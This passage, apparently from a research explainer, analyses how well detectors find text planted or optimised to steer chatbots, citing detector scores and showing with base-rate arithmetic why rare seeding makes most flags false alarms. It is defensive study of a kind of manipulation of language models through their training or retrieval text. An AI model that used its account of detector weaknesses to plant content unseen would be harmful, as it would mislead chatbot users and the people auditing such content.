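Neither method detects seeding, because somebody can plant a term in text written entirely by hand, and most synthetic text promotes nothing. Even a successful campaign would be too small to change the statistics of a whole corpus. Chu and colleagues measured the errors that result from using AI-writing detectors to find text optimised for chatbots. They ran the detectors on a test set from their collection of 3,200 optimised and unoptimised texts. Pangram, a commercial detector, seemed to spot optimised pages well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and the share caught) of 0.876. But it correctly classified only 19% of the AI-written pages that nobody had optimised. Another detector, GPTZero, caught only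 7% of the pages that people had optimised by hand.

Chu and colleagues then trained a detector on pairs of texts to raise its score when somebody optimised a page and keep it the same when a model only polished the grammar. This raised F1 to 0.944, and accuracy was at least 88% in every group. So a detector can learn to tell optimisation from ordinary AI writing, at least for methods like those in its training examples.

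### Rare seeding makes most alarms false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Let π be the share of new terms that somebody seeded, c the share of seeded terms that the test catches, and f the share of natural terms that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged term really was seeded is

P(seeded | flagged) = cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π))

If 100 of 100,000 new terms were seeded, a test that catches 90% of seeded terms and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 90 seeded terms and 4,995 natural ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged terms would be seeded. For half of them to be seeded, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

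Nobody knows the real value of π for new words. Test collections usually contain a far higher share of planted material than real text does, which makes detectors look better than they are. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), for example, combines 311 Wikipedia hoaxes with about 30,000 genuine articles on similar subjects. Even at that ratio, only 16% of the articles the same test flagged would be hoaxes.

Chu and colleagues trained a detector for optimised pages and ran it on 10,095 pages from Google and Gemini search results. It flagged 8.9% of all the pages and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. Its reported scores imply that it caught about 92% of the optimised pages in the test set and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the others. If it made errors at the same rates on live pages, the true share of optimised pages would be about 5%, and nearly half of the flagged pages would be false alarms. The error rates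 on live pages could easily differ, since the test set had its own mix of human and AI writing.

Combining signs helps a lot if their false alarms are independent. In the example with 100,000 terms, suppose a second sign also catches 90% of seeded terms and wrongly flags 5% of natural ones. About 24% of the terms with both signs would be seeded, as would 85% of the terms that also had a third such sign.

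In practice, false alarms tend to occur together. For example, a product launch produces a sudden start, a small group of authors and repeated phrasing. If 60% of the natural terms that show the first sign also show the second, only 2.6% of the terms with both signs would be seeded. Additional signs are more useful when they have different innocent causes, such as a sudden start and a false publication date. A record of payment would be even more useful, but Tang and colleagues had one only for the two articles they had ordered themselves.
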